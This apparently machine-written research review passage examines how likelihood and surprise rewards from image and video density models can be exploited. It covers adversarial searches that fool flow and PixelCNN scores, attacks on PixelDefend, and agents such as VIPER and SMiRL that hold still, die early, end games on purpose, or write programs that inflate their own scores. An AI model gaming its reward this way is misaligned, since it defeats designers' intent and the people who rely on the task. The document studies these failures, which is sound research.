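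The case that the model overrates an image is weaker for flat grey. The CIFAR-10 model gives a grey square 1,800 bits, or a probability of 2⁻¹⁸⁰⁰. That is too high only if cameras produce such a picture less than once in 2¹⁸⁰⁰ photographs, and fog or a covered lens surely produces one more often. The model may well be underrating flat grey, even though it ranks flat grey above every real photograph. This supports the typical-set view for the images that would give an agent the highest reward.

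### Local features and thin regions

Neither account explains why house numbers in particular score well, and the training objective doesn't explain it either. *Why Normalizing Flows Fail to Detect Out-of-Distribution Data* proves that for any bounded density, there is another that has the same value on every training image and is arbitrarily high on any finite set of other images. Both fit the training data equally well, so which one training finds depends on the model's architecture.

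The paper traces the effect to the layers of the flows it examined. Each layer hides some of the pixels, predicts them from the rest and then rescales the prediction errors. Magnifying the errors raises the likelihood only if they are small, so an image scores well whenever the layers predict its hidden pixels accurately. In most images a pixel resembles its neighbours, so a flow trained on clothing could predict the hidden pixels of a handwritten digit almost as well as those of a shirt. Its predictions were best on backgrounds and large patches of one colour.

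Hiding whole halves of the image did not fully prevent this. An early layer encoded information about the top half in the bottom half, and a later layer used it. When the researchers forced the prediction through a bottleneck, the clothing model scored digits lower than clothing. A model of faces improved too, but still scored house numbers slightly higher than faces.

Kamkari, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox*, explain how a region can have high density and still produce no samples. Their example is a three-dimensional model that mixes two Gaussians. The Gaussian for familiar data is shaped like a pancake, with width σ in two directions and a small thickness ε in the third. The one for unfamiliar data is shaped like a needle, with length σ in one direction and thickness ε in the other two, and the model samples from it with a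 small probability δ. The needle has the higher peak density whenever ε is smaller than about σδ. With σ = 1, ε = 0.001 and δ = 0.01, only 1% of samples come from the needle, but its peak density is about ten times the pancake's.

A region's local intrinsic dimension is the number of directions in which it extends, which is two for the pancake and one for the needle. Simple images have fewer ways to vary, so a model can assign high density to the area around them without giving them much total probability. In a flow trained on clothing, the estimated dimension was indeed lower around digits than around clothing. The effect goes only one way because high density around images from a more complex source would cover so much volume that the model would start to generate them.

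Kamkari and colleagues dispute that poor fit is the cause. They found that models also score unfamiliar images higher than their own samples. This is a strong reply, because a model by definition describes its own samples perfectly. It does not show that the model describes photographs correctly, so Zhang and colleagues could still be right about the house numbers. The reply matters more for an agent rewarded by the model, because the agent gets the same reward whether or not the model is right about photographs. Kamkari and colleagues use the preference for local features to explain why real house numbers fall in the thin regions, so their account complements the one based on architecture.

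### Changing the coordinates

A density depends on the units and coordinates used to describe the data. Suppose a machine cuts squares with sides spread evenly between 0 and 2 metres, so that every side length has the same density. If we describe the same squares by their area instead, the density at side length s is 1/(4s), and a square with a half-metre side has four times the density of one with a two-metre side.

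Le Lan and Dinh (2020) generalise this in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*. If an invertible function f maps x to f(x), the log-likelihood changes by −log |det ∂f/∂x|, the same correction for stretching that normalizing flows use. This change usually differs between observations, so an agent rewarded for log-likelihood in the new coordinates gets extra reward for observations in regions that f compresses.

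They prove that this freedom to choose coordinates is almost unlimited. For a distribution with positive density throughout a convex region, some choice of coordinates makes every density equal, which removes the ranking. Another choice can make the densities match almost any continuous positive score, including one that reverses the original ranking. With two or more dimensions, a change of coordinates can even swap the densities of two chosen points without changing the overall distribution. Typicality has the same problem because it depends on the same densities.

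They also give an example with pixel colours. Most pixels are dark and spread over many shades, while about one in a thousand is white and falls in a region of colour space with a thousandth of the volume. Both groups have the same density, so a perfect density model does not distinguish the white pixels, although anyone looking at the picture would.

Zhang and colleagues reply that an impossible observation has zero density in all coordinates, so no transformation can give it a higher density than a possible one. Le Lan and Dinh answer that even slight Gaussian noise in the data makes every image possible. A firmer limit is that the argument applies only to densities, whereas autoregressive models such as PixelCNN assign probabilities to whole-number pixel values. Relabelling those values does not change their probabilities, although the choice of how finely to divide colours still matters.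 Most of the transformations in the proofs are also contrived. The argument still rules out the idea that a continuous density has one natural highest-scoring observation, which a good enough model would find.

### Whether better models would remove the exploit

If estimation error is the cause, a perfect model would give house numbers a probability of zero, and an agent rewarded for likelihood would gain nothing by showing them. But even this model would have a most probable photograph, presumably a very plain one, and the agent could show it repeatedly, as with the all-heads sequence. Better estimation would confine the exploit to observations that the training data could contain. Accounts based on typical sets, entropy and low dimension all predict that the exploit survives in a perfect model. Le Lan and Dinh's argument implies that, for continuous data, changing the coordinates would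 also change which observations the agent could exploit.

If the cause is a preference for local features, the architecture matters more than the fit. Just and Ghosal's results on clothing and digits support this. Their models that assigned higher likelihood to new clothing pictures were worse at telling clothing from digits, which is the task that would matter for a reward. A small autoregressive flow reached an average log-likelihood of 613 on new clothing pictures and an AUROC of about 92% against digits. A much larger one reached 1,749 but only about 74%, and the most flexible model reached 1,906 but did no better than guessing.

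When an agent is rewarded for surprisal, improving the model reduces only the KL term of that reward. Even a perfect model of random static would assign the static a surprisal of 8 bits per value, more than three times the 2.50 bits that Shen and colleagues reported for CIFAR-10 photographs.

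## Searching directly for inputs that fool the score

If a model gives its highest scores to images that its training data would almost never contain, an optimiser should be able to find them. Several groups have tried this by letting an algorithm change a picture until its score had moved as far as possible, rather than scoring a fixed collection of pictures. Most of these algorithms could set every pixel directly, which an agent usually cannot, so the tests strongly favour the attacker.

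### Small changes to the pixels

Pope, Balaji and Feizi (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness of Flow-Based Generative Models*, measured how far a small change to an image could move its likelihood under a normalizing flow. For a real photograph x, they searched for the change δ that minimizes log p(x + δ), and for an image of random pixels, they searched for the change that maximizes it. No pixel value could change by more than ε, which was 8 on the 0 to 255 scale in their main tests.

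The search uses the gradient of the log-likelihood, which gives the slope for every pixel value at once. The algorithm moves each value a small step in the helpful direction, pulls back any value that has passed the limit, and repeats. The table gives the average surprisal, in bits per dimension, of real test pictures after this search.

| Largest change to any pixel value | Glow trained on CIFAR-10 | Glow trained on bedroom photographs |
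|---|---|---|
| None | 3.4 | 2.4 |
| 1 | 6.3 | 5.5 |
| 2 | 14 | 8.5 |
| 4 | 320 | 15.2 |
| 8 | 2,000,000 | 27.0 |

A change of two steps, which a person would hardly notice, pushed CIFAR-10 pictures well past the 8 bits per value that plain storage uses. At eight steps, the average was about six billion bits per picture, though this probably isn't typical because a few extreme pictures can dominate an average. One example, a picture of a frog, went from 1.6 to 150 bits per dimension. The bedroom model never got past 37, even with changes of 32 steps.

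The pattern of the change mattered much more than its size. Against RealNVP, another flow, 50 rounds of the search raised the score of celebrity faces from 2.9 to 24.9 bits per dimension, while uniform random noise raised it only to 5.8. Pope and colleagues made Glow much less sensitive by training it on a mixture of ordinary and perturbed pictures, which they call hybrid adversarial training.

In the other direction, the search lowered the score of an image of random pixels to 4.2 bits per dimension, close to the 3.4 of real photographs, though the image still looked like noise. For comparison, Nalisnick and colleagues' Glow model gave random pixels about 15.8.

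Lowering the likelihood of an ordinary picture would exploit a reward for surprise, since a familiar scene would count as new. Raising the likelihood of noise would exploit a reward for imitation, since meaningless observations would count as expert behaviour. But an agent rewarded for likelihood has little reason to disguise noise, because a plain grey square scores far better and requires no search.

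### The direction in which the data vary least

Pope and colleagues explain the sensitivity with a simple case. If the flow's function is linear, the model is a Gaussian with some mean μ and covariance matrix K, and

log p(x) = constant − ½(x − μ)ᵀK⁻¹(x − μ).

Suppose the search starts at the mean and can move a distance of at most ε. It then has to find the step δ that maximises ½δᵀK⁻¹δ. The solution is δ = ε·u_min, where u_min is the direction in which the data vary least. This step lowers the log-likelihood by ε²/(2λ_min), where λ_min is the variance in that direction. The direction is also the best choice for a single change that the attacker adds to every picture.

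If data has a standard deviation of 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a step of length 1 lowers the log-likelihood by 0.005 nats in the wide direction and by 50 nats, or 10,000 times as much, in the narrow one. In photographs, neighbouring pixels usually have similar values, so the narrow directions are probably fine patterns in which neighbours differ. A change too faint to see can therefore make a photograph extremely improbable.

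The Gaussian also shows why the two attacks are unequal. Moving away from the mean can lower the log-likelihood without limit, but moving towards it can raise the log-likelihood only as far as the peak, which is 0.72 bits per dimension above a typical sample. Real models have higher peaks than this, but the log-likelihood can still fall without limit when the model defines a density.

### Attacks that take a PixelCNN into account

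Some researchers hoped density models could catch adversarial examples aimed at image classifiers, on the theory that the small changes make a picture improbable. *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2018) tested this with a PixelCNN that averaged 3.02 bits per dimension on new CIFAR-10 pictures. Flagging pictures above 4.68 bits per dimension wrongly flagged 1% of ordinary pictures and caught 99.7% of adversarial examples when the attack wasn't designed to fool the PixelCNN.

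They then added the PixelCNN's surprisal to the quantity the search minimised. The search now found pictures that the classifier mislabelled and that the PixelCNN rated as more probable than the originals, and the same cut-off detected none of them. Likelihood had separated the two groups almost perfectly until the search optimised for it, so a high detection rate on ordinary attacks is very weak evidence that a likelihood reward would withstand optimisation.

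Uesato and colleagues also attacked PixelDefend, a defence that uses the PixelCNN to clean pictures before they reach the classifier. It changes each picture to make it more probable, by up to 16 steps per pixel value in their tests. The classifier was 75% accurate against the strongest attack in PixelDefend's original evaluation. Attacks that followed gradients through the whole procedure had failed because the gradients fade over the many cleaning steps. Uesato and colleagues instead used a method that needs no gradients. It shifts all the pixels by a random pattern and by its opposite, compares the two results, and averages over many patterns to estimate a useful direction. This attack reduced accuracy to 10% or less, no better than guessing among ten classes.

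The failure here was in the classifier behind the cleaning step, so this result is less direct evidence about likelihood scores than the one above. But it shows that a system can look robust simply because the attack was weak. Uesato and colleagues use "obscurity" to mean the difference between a model's true worst-case error and the error that a particular attack finds.

### The most probable pictures in a diffusion model

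The attacks above stay close to a starting picture. Karczewski and colleagues removed that restriction and looked for the most probable images a diffusion model could produce. A diffusion model often adds a little randomness at each step as it turns noise into a picture. Their method runs this process part of the way, then leaves out the randomness and steers towards the most probable way to finish the picture. The steering is exact only when the data are Gaussian, so even higher-scoring images may exist for other data. An exact version for such data would take at least 6,000 times as much computation per step on CIFAR-10.

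The approximation worked well enough in tests on CIFAR-10. The researchers compared its results with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample scored higher. In bits per dimension, where lower values mean higher density, ordinary samples from one CIFAR-10 model averaged 4.17 and images from the most extreme search averaged 0.24. For a model of 256-by-256-pixel faces, the averages were 1.01 and −4.01, a difference of nearly a million bits per image. (Values can be negative because densities can exceed 1.)

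None of the high-scoring images looked like good photographs. They were blank when the search took over at a high noise level, looked like cartoons at a moderate level, and were blurred at a low level. The training sets contained no cartoons. The researchers also saw cartoons and blur in Stable Diffusion 2.1, a widely used image generator that works on compressed codes instead of pixels, even though they had asked it for photographs. The cartoons are less surprising there because a general image generator was presumably trained on many drawings.

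This fits the earlier measurements well. Sketches, blurred images and flat colour scored too high when researchers tested them, and an optimiser that was free to make any image produced the same kinds of image. The agreement matters because the search might have ended in meaningless speckle that happened to score well, and we would have learned little from that about what an agent would do in a room.

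In a follow-up, *Devil is in the Details*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2025) found a much simpler way to raise the density. Multiplying the starting noise by a number below 1 removes detail from the finished picture while mostly preserving its content. They derived a condition under which this also raises the density. It held for 97% of the starting points they tested on a CIFAR-10 model and for all of those they tested on a large ImageNet model. Lowering this one number therefore steadily raises the score. They warn that pushing the density too far produces nonsense images, because the network is accurate only near typical inputs.

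### A close fit is no guarantee

In *Understanding the Limitations of Conditional Generative Models*, Fetaya, Jacobsen and colleagues (2019) prove that even a nearly perfect fit to the data does not guarantee that a model has no inputs that fool it. The model they consider has a separate density for each class. It labels an input by comparing those densities and rejects the input if its likelihood is too low.

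The counterexample uses a ball of radius 1 inside a thin shell of thickness Δ. Nearly all inputs of class A lie in the shell, with a tiny fraction λ₁ in the ball. Class B lies mostly far away, with a still smaller fraction λ₂ in the ball, so an input in the ball almost certainly belongs to A. The model describes B perfectly but spreads A's probability evenly over the combined volume of the ball and shell. In many dimensions, almost all of that volume is in the shell, so the model gives A practically no probability in the ball and labels everything there as B.

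With 3,072 dimensions, Δ = 0.1, λ₁ = 10⁻⁶ and λ₂ = 10⁻⁹, the KL divergence from the truth to the model is about 0.00014 nats. Yet an attacker can make the model mislabel almost any input of class A, which is nearly half of the data, by moving it inward by at most 0.1. The move raises the log-likelihood by about 270 nats, so a lower limit on likelihood would never detect the change.

The geometry is contrived, and the true density also rises on the way in, so the mistake is in the label, not the likelihood. Fetaya and colleagues leave open whether the model or the data causes the problem. But the proof does show that a small average error doesn't guarantee safety, because there can still be many places where small changes do harm.

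### Attacks since 2025

Most of the newer attacks target anomaly detectors. These score novelty in a broad sense, by rating how unusual a picture is, but often do not define a density. *RODEO* (2025) describes the usual attack, which raises the anomaly scores of familiar pictures and lowers those of unusual ones. *Mitigating Spurious Negative Pairs for Robust Industrial Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports results for ten detectors under a strong attack. On CIFAR-10, the seven without special training had AUROCs between 0.7% and 16.6%, which means the attack almost reversed their rankings. The three trained to resist attacks had AUROCs between 2.0% and 29.6%, still worse than random guessing.

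Detectors built on large pretrained vision models can still be fooled. *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* (2025) tested a detector whose defence includes randomly shifting the input. The attack averaged over ten such shifts at each step and reduced the AUROC on photographs of industrial products from 97.7% to 67.1%. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (2026) compares detectors, including under attacks of increasing strength.

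*PeTeR* (2026) tests probabilistic circuits, density models whose structure makes exact likelihoods easy to calculate, on data made of 16 to 1,000 yes-or-no values. The attack greedily flips values to lower the likelihood as much as possible, with randomly flipped data as a comparison. The search doesn't need smooth pixel values, so it could also work on game states or other symbolic observations.

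### Searching without gradients

An agent trained by reinforcement learning does not normally see the gradient of its reward with respect to each pixel. The attack on PixelDefend shows that a search can succeed without this gradient, but it took a lot of computation. Uesato and colleagues estimated that gradient-free methods are orders of magnitude less efficient than gradient-based ones.

Gradient-free search sometimes does better than gradient-based search. Fetaya and colleagues used both to attack a version of Glow, trying to fool its labels and its likelihood check together. On CIFAR-10, the gradient-based attack succeeded on 3% to 6% of pictures, while the gradient-free attack succeeded on all of them. The gradient-free attack uses only whether each attempt passed. It starts from a real picture of the wrong class and moves towards the target picture while continuing to pass. On MNIST's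 handwritten digits, it failed every time.

When the researchers blended two CIFAR-10 photographs from different classes in varying proportions, every blend passed the likelihood check, and the blends were on average slightly more probable than the real photographs. Blends of two digits were much less probable than real digits. The attack on photographs could therefore follow a path of blends that passed the check, while the attack on digits could not. When the researchers put the digits on photographic backgrounds, the blends again scored at least as well as the real pictures. An agent that learns by trial and error also depends on such paths, which seem to be easier to find in complicated images.

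Reinforcement learning can find ways to inflate a likelihood. In *Likelihood Hacking in Probabilistic Program Synthesis*, Karwowski, Kaddar and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to write small statistical programs that explain three yes-or-no outcomes. The reward was the log-likelihood that each program reported for those outcomes. A probability cannot exceed 1, so no valid program can score above 0. By the fifth training step in both runs, a check of eight programs found one whose probabilities did not add up to 1. The most extreme programs scored between 7 and 20 nats, and 7 nats would mean a "probability" of about 1,100. These programs added an arbitrary bonus to their own score, sometimes under a label such as "regularisation".

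These programs stayed rare, with 64 positive scores among 17,522 valid programs in one run and 42 among 17,042 in the other. The instructions also listed the bonus command as allowed, and the language model was writing the scorer, whereas an agent with a camera can only choose the scorer's input. The experiment by Karwowski and colleagues is good evidence that reward numbers alone are enough to find a simple exploit, but not that they are enough to find a precise pattern of 3,072 pixel values.

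### When the scorer keeps learning

All the image attacks above targeted models that had finished training. An agent rewarded for surprise is usually scored by a model that keeps training on what the agent sees, so an image that fools the model at first may stop working after further training.

In the linear case, retraining the model on the altered pictures gives limited protection. Pope and colleagues point out that if an attacker adds the same change to every picture, retraining moves only the model's mean. The covariance stays the same, so the attacker can repeat the step with the same effect. In the example with a standard deviation of 0.1 in the narrow direction, each step of length 1 would add another 50 nats to the score.

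The outcome depends on which observations the model retains. If it retrains on equal parts of the old and the changed pictures, the variance in that direction grows from 0.01 to 0.26, and the next step of the same size scores only about 4 nats. So a scorer that forgets old observations is much easier to exploit repeatedly than one that keeps them. Deep models presumably have many narrow directions, and an agent with full control of the pixels might move to a new one each time the model adapted. These experiments do not show how quickly that would happen.

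When an agent is rewarded for likelihood, an exploit continues to be rewarded indefinitely if the model was trained once on expert recordings and then frozen. If the model also learns from the agent's own observations, repeating the exploit makes it more probable under the model, which increases the reward.

### What an agent can put in front of its camera

The attack that took Glow to two million bits per dimension needs exact control over thousands of pixel values, which a robot does not have, and slight movement or sensor noise would probably spoil the pattern. However, Uesato and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed pictures and solid objects fooled image classifiers, so an agent that can make or choose objects might fool a density model in a similar way.

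An agent using cruder methods would still earn part of the reward. In the RealNVP tests, random noise raised the surprisal of images of faces and bedrooms by about an eighth as much as the best search did. An agent might produce such noise without any knowledge of the model by dimming the lights until the camera image turned grainy.

The high-likelihood images are much easier to reach, because a bare wall or an unfocused lens gives something close to them. Karczewski and colleagues also mention an earlier finding that inserting a grey patch into an image raised its likelihood under a flow model, and holding up a grey card would have a similar effect. The choice of object could matter too, since they found that their ImageNet model's likelihoods for "fox" and "whistle" differed significantly. The searches are therefore stronger evidence against rewarding likelihood than the size of the numbers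 suggests, because the largest numbers come from attacks that an agent with a camera could hardly carry out.

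## Agents rewarded for probable observations

An agent will not necessarily learn to seek out a bare wall, even if one would score well. Researchers have trained agents on likelihood rewards since at least 2019, mostly to produce useful behaviour rather than to find exploits. Some of these agents learned to play games or control simulated robots well, while others hardly moved.

### How VIPER works

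The best-known likelihood reward is VIPER (Video Prediction Rewards), by Escontrela and colleagues. It starts with videos of experts. For simulated bodies and Atari games, the experts were agents trained on the real task reward, and the researchers kept only the best 50 or 100 of every 1,000 episodes. For robot arms, a motion-planning program produced 100 demonstrations of each task.

In the video model, one network compresses each 64 by 64 pixel frame into a grid of codes, each taken from a learned dictionary of 1,024 entries. An autoregressive transformer, the type of network behind most language models, then predicts each code from the codes before it, including those of earlier frames. The frame's exact likelihood is intractable, as it is for variational autoencoders, so VIPER uses the likelihood of the codes instead. Anything the codes leave out cannot affect the reward. For example,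 when the codes were too small, they left out the ball in the game Breakout.

The researchers froze the video model before training any agents. At each step, the agent receives

r = ln p(next frame | last k frames) + β × exploration bonus.

Escontrela and colleagues justify the bonus with the biased coin described earlier, since an agent can match the expert videos only if the entropy of its observations stays high. They use an existing novelty reward in place of computing this entropy. One version rewards the agent when several models disagree about what will happen next. This bonus probably fades as those models learn the environment, but the likelihood reward does not, so the bonus is only a rough substitute for entropy.

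The VIPER experiments covered 15 tasks in which simulated bodies balance, swing or run, 7 Atari games and 6 robot-arm tasks. The agents saw only pixels and never received the task reward. On the body-control tasks, they came close to expert agents that had the task reward and full information about the body's state. They also approached the experts' scores on Atari. On the robot-arm tasks, they beat agents trained on the task reward, which arrived only after a long series of correct actions. Agents can therefore learn skilled behaviour from a likelihood reward, at least with the bonus and the adjustments below.

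### When VIPER agents stopped moving

Escontrela and colleagues report several failures, but they measured only some of them.

| Version of VIPER | Measured | Mentioned without data |
|---|---|---|
| Robot arms at the full frame rate | – | The model rated stationary video as highly probable, and agents rarely moved |
| No exploration bonus (β = 0) | Much worse performance on body-control tasks | – |
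| A scorer based on BYOL, which predicts features of future frames | Moderate performance, below that of the usual model | Agents often settled into a fixed pose that scored well |
| Fewer earlier frames | Worse performance on body-control tasks | With no earlier frames, agents would stay still on many tasks (a prediction) |
| Pong with the scoreboard visible | Worse performance than with the scoreboard hidden | Play became more erratic once the opponent had scored |

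The robot arm is the clearest example of an exploit. The researchers suspect that the exploit arose partly because the arm accelerated slowly in the demonstrations while the controller ran at a high frequency, so adjacent frames looked almost the same. A model trained on such video learns to predict that the next frame will probably match the current one, and an agent can make that prediction correct by staying still.

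Their remedy was to use only every fourth frame, both to train the model and to compute the reward. Suppose an expert's arm moves so slowly that the image changes only once every ten frames, and the model cannot predict when. The model then gives an unchanged next frame a probability of 0.9 and a changed one 0.1, so staying still earns 2.2 nats more than moving. Over a gap of four frames, the probabilities are 0.6 and 0.4, and the advantage falls to 0.4 nats. Moving would become the better choice only at a gap of six. Skipping frames therefore weakens the incentive to stay still, by an amount that depends on how fast the expert moves.

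Longer context helps for a related reason. If the model scores each frame on its own, the agent's best policy is to find the most probable frame and stay there. With some history, the model can predict that a body in mid-stride will keep moving. A longer history can also show that the agent has waited longer than any expert did, but the training videos contain no such waits, so the model isn't guaranteed to score them low.

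The fixed pose under the BYOL scorer probably has a similar explanation. This scorer makes a single prediction instead of assigning probabilities to many possible futures. Escontrela and colleagues found it inaccurate more than a few steps ahead, and a body that holds still is much easier to predict.

Agents without the exploration bonus may have failed because they found observations that scored better than expert behaviour, as the coin example suggests, or because they never discovered the expert behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning from Cross-domain Videos with Video Prediction Model* (Yang, Zu and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of VIPER that first translates the agent's frames into the visual style of the expert videos. Removing the bonus improved performance on some tasks but badly hurt it on others, such as making a simulated cheetah run. If degenerate behaviour always scored best,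 removing the bonus should not have helped on any task, unless holding still suited the task, as it does when balancing a pole. The test covered only three tasks, with three runs each.

The Pong result is more a failure of the reward than an exploit. The opponent's score was always zero in the expert videos, so after the opponent's first point, every frame showed a score that was absent from the model's training data. The agent could not undo this, and the reward became noisier. Yang and colleagues found that ordinary VIPER still worked reasonably well when the agent's body was a different colour from the expert's, but its performance dropped sharply when the body was thicker.

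### Later rewards from video and motion models

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) argue in *Diffusion Reward* that log-likelihood is a poor reward even for competent behaviour, because VIPER's scores dropped sharply on expert videos that the model had not seen in training. They instead use a diffusion model to predict the next frame and reward the agent when the model's confidence in that prediction is high, regardless of which frame actually follows. This resembles rewarding a language model for its own confidence. An agent could presumably exploit it by staying wherever the model's confidence is high, whether or not the predictions are correct.

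Their agents also received the task reward and a novelty bonus. In nine of the ten tasks, they gave the novelty bonus a weight of 0.95 and the video reward 0.05. Performance dropped significantly when the novelty weight was too low, and Huang and colleagues suggest that an agent guided mainly by the video reward gets stuck in local optima. In the tenth task, where a robot hand had to turn a pen, they removed the novelty bonus because it could lead the hand to drop the pen. They also found that one or two earlier frames were enough and that four or eight were slightly worse, unlike in VIPER.

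With these weights, Diffusion Reward did much better than the task reward alone. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) later found the opposite in *Disentangling Task-Relevant Latent Dynamics for Reward Modeling*, where they added several learned rewards to the task reward in two sets of simulated robot tasks. The table shows the average success rate at the end of training.

| Learned reward added | MetaWorld (12 tasks) | ManiSkill (4 tasks) |
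|---|---|---|
| None | 56.8% | 74.6% |
| VIPER | 39.9% | 40.9% |
| Diffusion Reward | 13.1% | 30.8% |
| ReWiND, which estimates progress on the task | 65.2% | 55.0% |
| DiTaR, the researchers' own | 94.3% | 87.5% |

VIPER and Diffusion Reward both made agents worse at tasks they could often learn without help. Li and colleagues do not describe what the failed agents did, so we cannot conclude from these numbers that the agents stood still. Li and colleagues were also testing these older methods as competitors to their own. Different weights might explain some of the disagreement with Huang and colleagues.

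In a second test by Li and colleagues, the older rewards responded more to lighting than to the order of frames. Shuffling nearby frames of expert MetaWorld videos, so that the movement no longer made sense, lowered VIPER's reward by 10% and Diffusion Reward's by less than 1%. A heavy change in lighting, with the robot's movements unchanged, altered them by 50% and 39%. An agent that could control the lighting might therefore gain more reward by changing it than by doing the task well, although the test gives only the size of the change in reward, not its direction.

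DiTaR rewards the change in a score instead of its level. It converts a prediction error e to φ = exp(−e), which lies between 0 and 1, and rewards the agent with the current φ minus the φ from a moment earlier. If the comparison is with the previous step, an episode's rewards add up to the final φ minus the first, which cannot exceed 1. An agent that finds a predictable pose and holds it gets no further reward, apart from a constant that the paper's rescaling adds to every step. When Li and colleagues rewarded the level of φ instead, agents learned more slowly on several tasks. This comparison isolates the effect of rewarding change better than the table does, since DiTaR also uses different features and much more varied training video.

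Rewards based on body movements have had mixed results. *SMP* (Mu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adds noise to a simulated humanoid's movements and rewards the agent when a diffusion model trained on human motion predicts that noise accurately. It also gives a task reward, which provides a separate reason to move. *Noise-conditioned Energy-based Annealed Rewards (NEAR)* (Diwan, Urain and colleagues, 2025) rewards closeness to expert data, measured on pairs of successive states. A body at rest differs from a running expert in every such pair, so resting probably earns little reward. Both papers report motion comparable to that of leading methods that train a second network to tell the agent from the expert.

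*Flow-Matched Motion Priors* (2026) compares several learned rewards for a walking humanoid. One of them, based on optimal transport, produced an agent that almost never fell but barely moved forward. With another reward, the agent moved at 0.78 metres per second when episodes began from poses in the recorded data, but at only 0.05 when they began from one fixed pose. An agent that starts upright can collect reward by standing still, but starting in mid-stride forces it to keep walking or fall.

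Systems that generate video or motion have the same problem, and the reward scores their output directly. *DynaForcing* (2026) warns that probable but static video can fully satisfy a reward for realism. *PAVXploreRL* (2026) finds that a reward based on predicted features tends to favour static scenes, and *Skeleton2Stage* (2026) finds that frozen or slow dancing can score highly on an imitation reward. All three add a term that discourages stillness. *SPAR* (2026) instead compares each video's prediction error with that of still clips made from two of its frames, so a completely still video gains nothing.

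*Frozen Flows Forget* (2026) identifies one cause of static predictions. When the future is uncertain, the prediction with the smallest average pixel error is a blend of the possible futures, and this blend hardly moves. Among the paper's own models, choosing by that error alone would have selected the most static one.

### A model that learns during the episode

Whereas VIPER compares the agent with somebody else's behaviour, surprise minimizing reinforcement learning (*SMiRL*; Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) compares it with its own recent past. At each step the agent acts, observes a new state s and receives the reward log p(s) under a density model fitted to the states it has already seen in that episode. The algorithm then refits the model to include s. The agent also sees the model's parameters and the number of steps so far, which lets it learn how its actions will affect later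 rewards. In the basic version, the algorithm resets the model at the start of each episode.

Most of the density models are very simple. In a small version of Tetris, the model records how often each cell of the board has been full. If a cell near the top has been full 5% of the time, leaving it empty reduces the agent's reward by 0.05 nats per step, and filling it reduces the reward by 3 nats per step. The agent therefore has a reason to clear rows, although nobody has told it the aim of the game.

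In *Emergent behavior by minimizing chaos*, Berseth (2020) points out that such an agent can raise its reward by visiting states that are already familiar or by acting so that its future states become familiar. His example is a robot that builds a shelter in changeable weather. Building is unfamiliar at first, but afterwards the robot sees the same interior every day.

With no task reward, SMiRL learned to play Tetris almost perfectly. It did not lose, and it played as well as an agent trained to avoid losing. In two scenarios from the shooting game Doom, it learned to dodge fireballs. A simulated humanoid learned to brace itself at the edge of a cliff, jump forward on a moving treadmill and stay on a pedestal while objects hit it. In a haunted-house maze, the agent had to pass through randomly placed doors to reach a room that its pursuers could not enter. SMiRL alone did not explore enough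 to find the room. With a bonus for visiting new places, the agent encountered more surprise early in the episode and much less later.

### The dark-room objection

An agent rewarded for avoiding surprise should apparently stay in a dark, quiet room. Critics of surprise minimisation as a theory of the brain call this the dark-room problem. Berseth and colleagues accept much of this criticism, saying that SMiRL may find trivial solutions in static environments, but they reply that many realistic environments are unstable. In Tetris the blocks keep falling whatever the agent does, so a passive agent soon faces an unfamiliar board.

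Berseth and colleagues tried to measure this instability by estimating the entropy of the states that different agents visit. In Tetris, SMiRL's entropy was 11.9 lower than that of an agent acting at random, while an agent rewarded for novelty was only 1.5 higher. Keeping order in Tetris takes skill, because even random play produces disorder. In the Atari game Berzerk, SMiRL's entropy was only 2.9 lower than the random agent's, and the novelty-seeking agent's was 17.2 higher. For this reason, they expected SMiRL to do poorly on most Atari games, and they deliberately chose unstable environments for their own tests.

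The reply works only while the agent has no stable place to retreat to. The safe room in the haunted house and the shelter are both, in effect, dark rooms that take some work to reach. Instability can make an agent learn skills on the way to such a place, but gives it no reason to do anything useful once there.

SMiRL agents also learned to end episodes early, a possibility the argument does not consider. In Doom they learned to die as soon as possible, which returned them to a familiar starting state, so the researchers had to make them invulnerable during training. In Tetris they quickly stacked the pieces into one tower to end the game, until the researchers changed the rules so that the episode continued after a loss. These details appear only in an appendix, without measurements, but they matter because the agents' success in both games depended on these changes. The humanoid results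 are less open to this doubt, because agents on the cliff and the pedestal still learned to avoid falls when every episode had a fixed length.

*Reinforcement Learning Generalization with Surprise Minimization* (Chen, 2020) answers the worry about degenerate behaviour by arguing that the best policy looks ahead rather than only visiting whatever is familiar now. Chen added a surprise-minimising reward to the task reward in two video games, this time with a model fitted across episodes. In BossFight, where the player must dodge lasers, the added reward improved performance on new levels. In CoinRun, where the player must find a coin, using a simple model lowered scores in training and made little difference on new levels. Chen also mentions that performance became poor when the surprise term dominated, which suggests that looking ahead does not by itself make that term safe.

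### Paying an agent to keep its surroundings recognisable

A designer might use a likelihood reward to stop an agent from disrupting its surroundings, on the theory that if the model assigns high probability to a room, the agent has not wrecked it. SMiRL offers some support, since its agents worked to restore order after a disturbance. In the experiment closest to this use, Berseth and colleagues filled the model's memory with a chosen Tetris pattern, such as a checkerboard, before the episode began. The agent then arranged its blocks to resemble the pattern.

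The observations that count as recognisable can change if the model keeps learning. Suppose its memory starts with 100 pictures of a room with a vase on the table, the vase then breaks, and the agent spends 300 steps in the room without it. The model now gives the vase a probability of 0.25, so the agent would lose reward by replacing the broken vase. Freezing the model prevents this, but a frozen model can still score stillness too highly or be very sensitive to lighting, as VIPER was.

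The agent is also rewarded for what it observes, not for the state of the room. In most VIPER tasks, a camera outside the agent's control filmed its body, so the agent could hold still but could not point the camera at a wall. None of these papers reports an agent that sought out a blank view, so that exploit remains an inference from the image measurements, although a robot with its own camera could easily try it.

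People and animals would also be a problem, because they move unpredictably. In the Atari game Assault, SMiRL hid on the left of the screen while shooting the enemy ships, and in Carnival, a shooting gallery, it reduced the number of moving objects. This behaviour did no harm because the goal of both games is to shoot things, but the same reward would give a household robot a reason to keep people out of the room.

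## Agents rewarded for surprising observations

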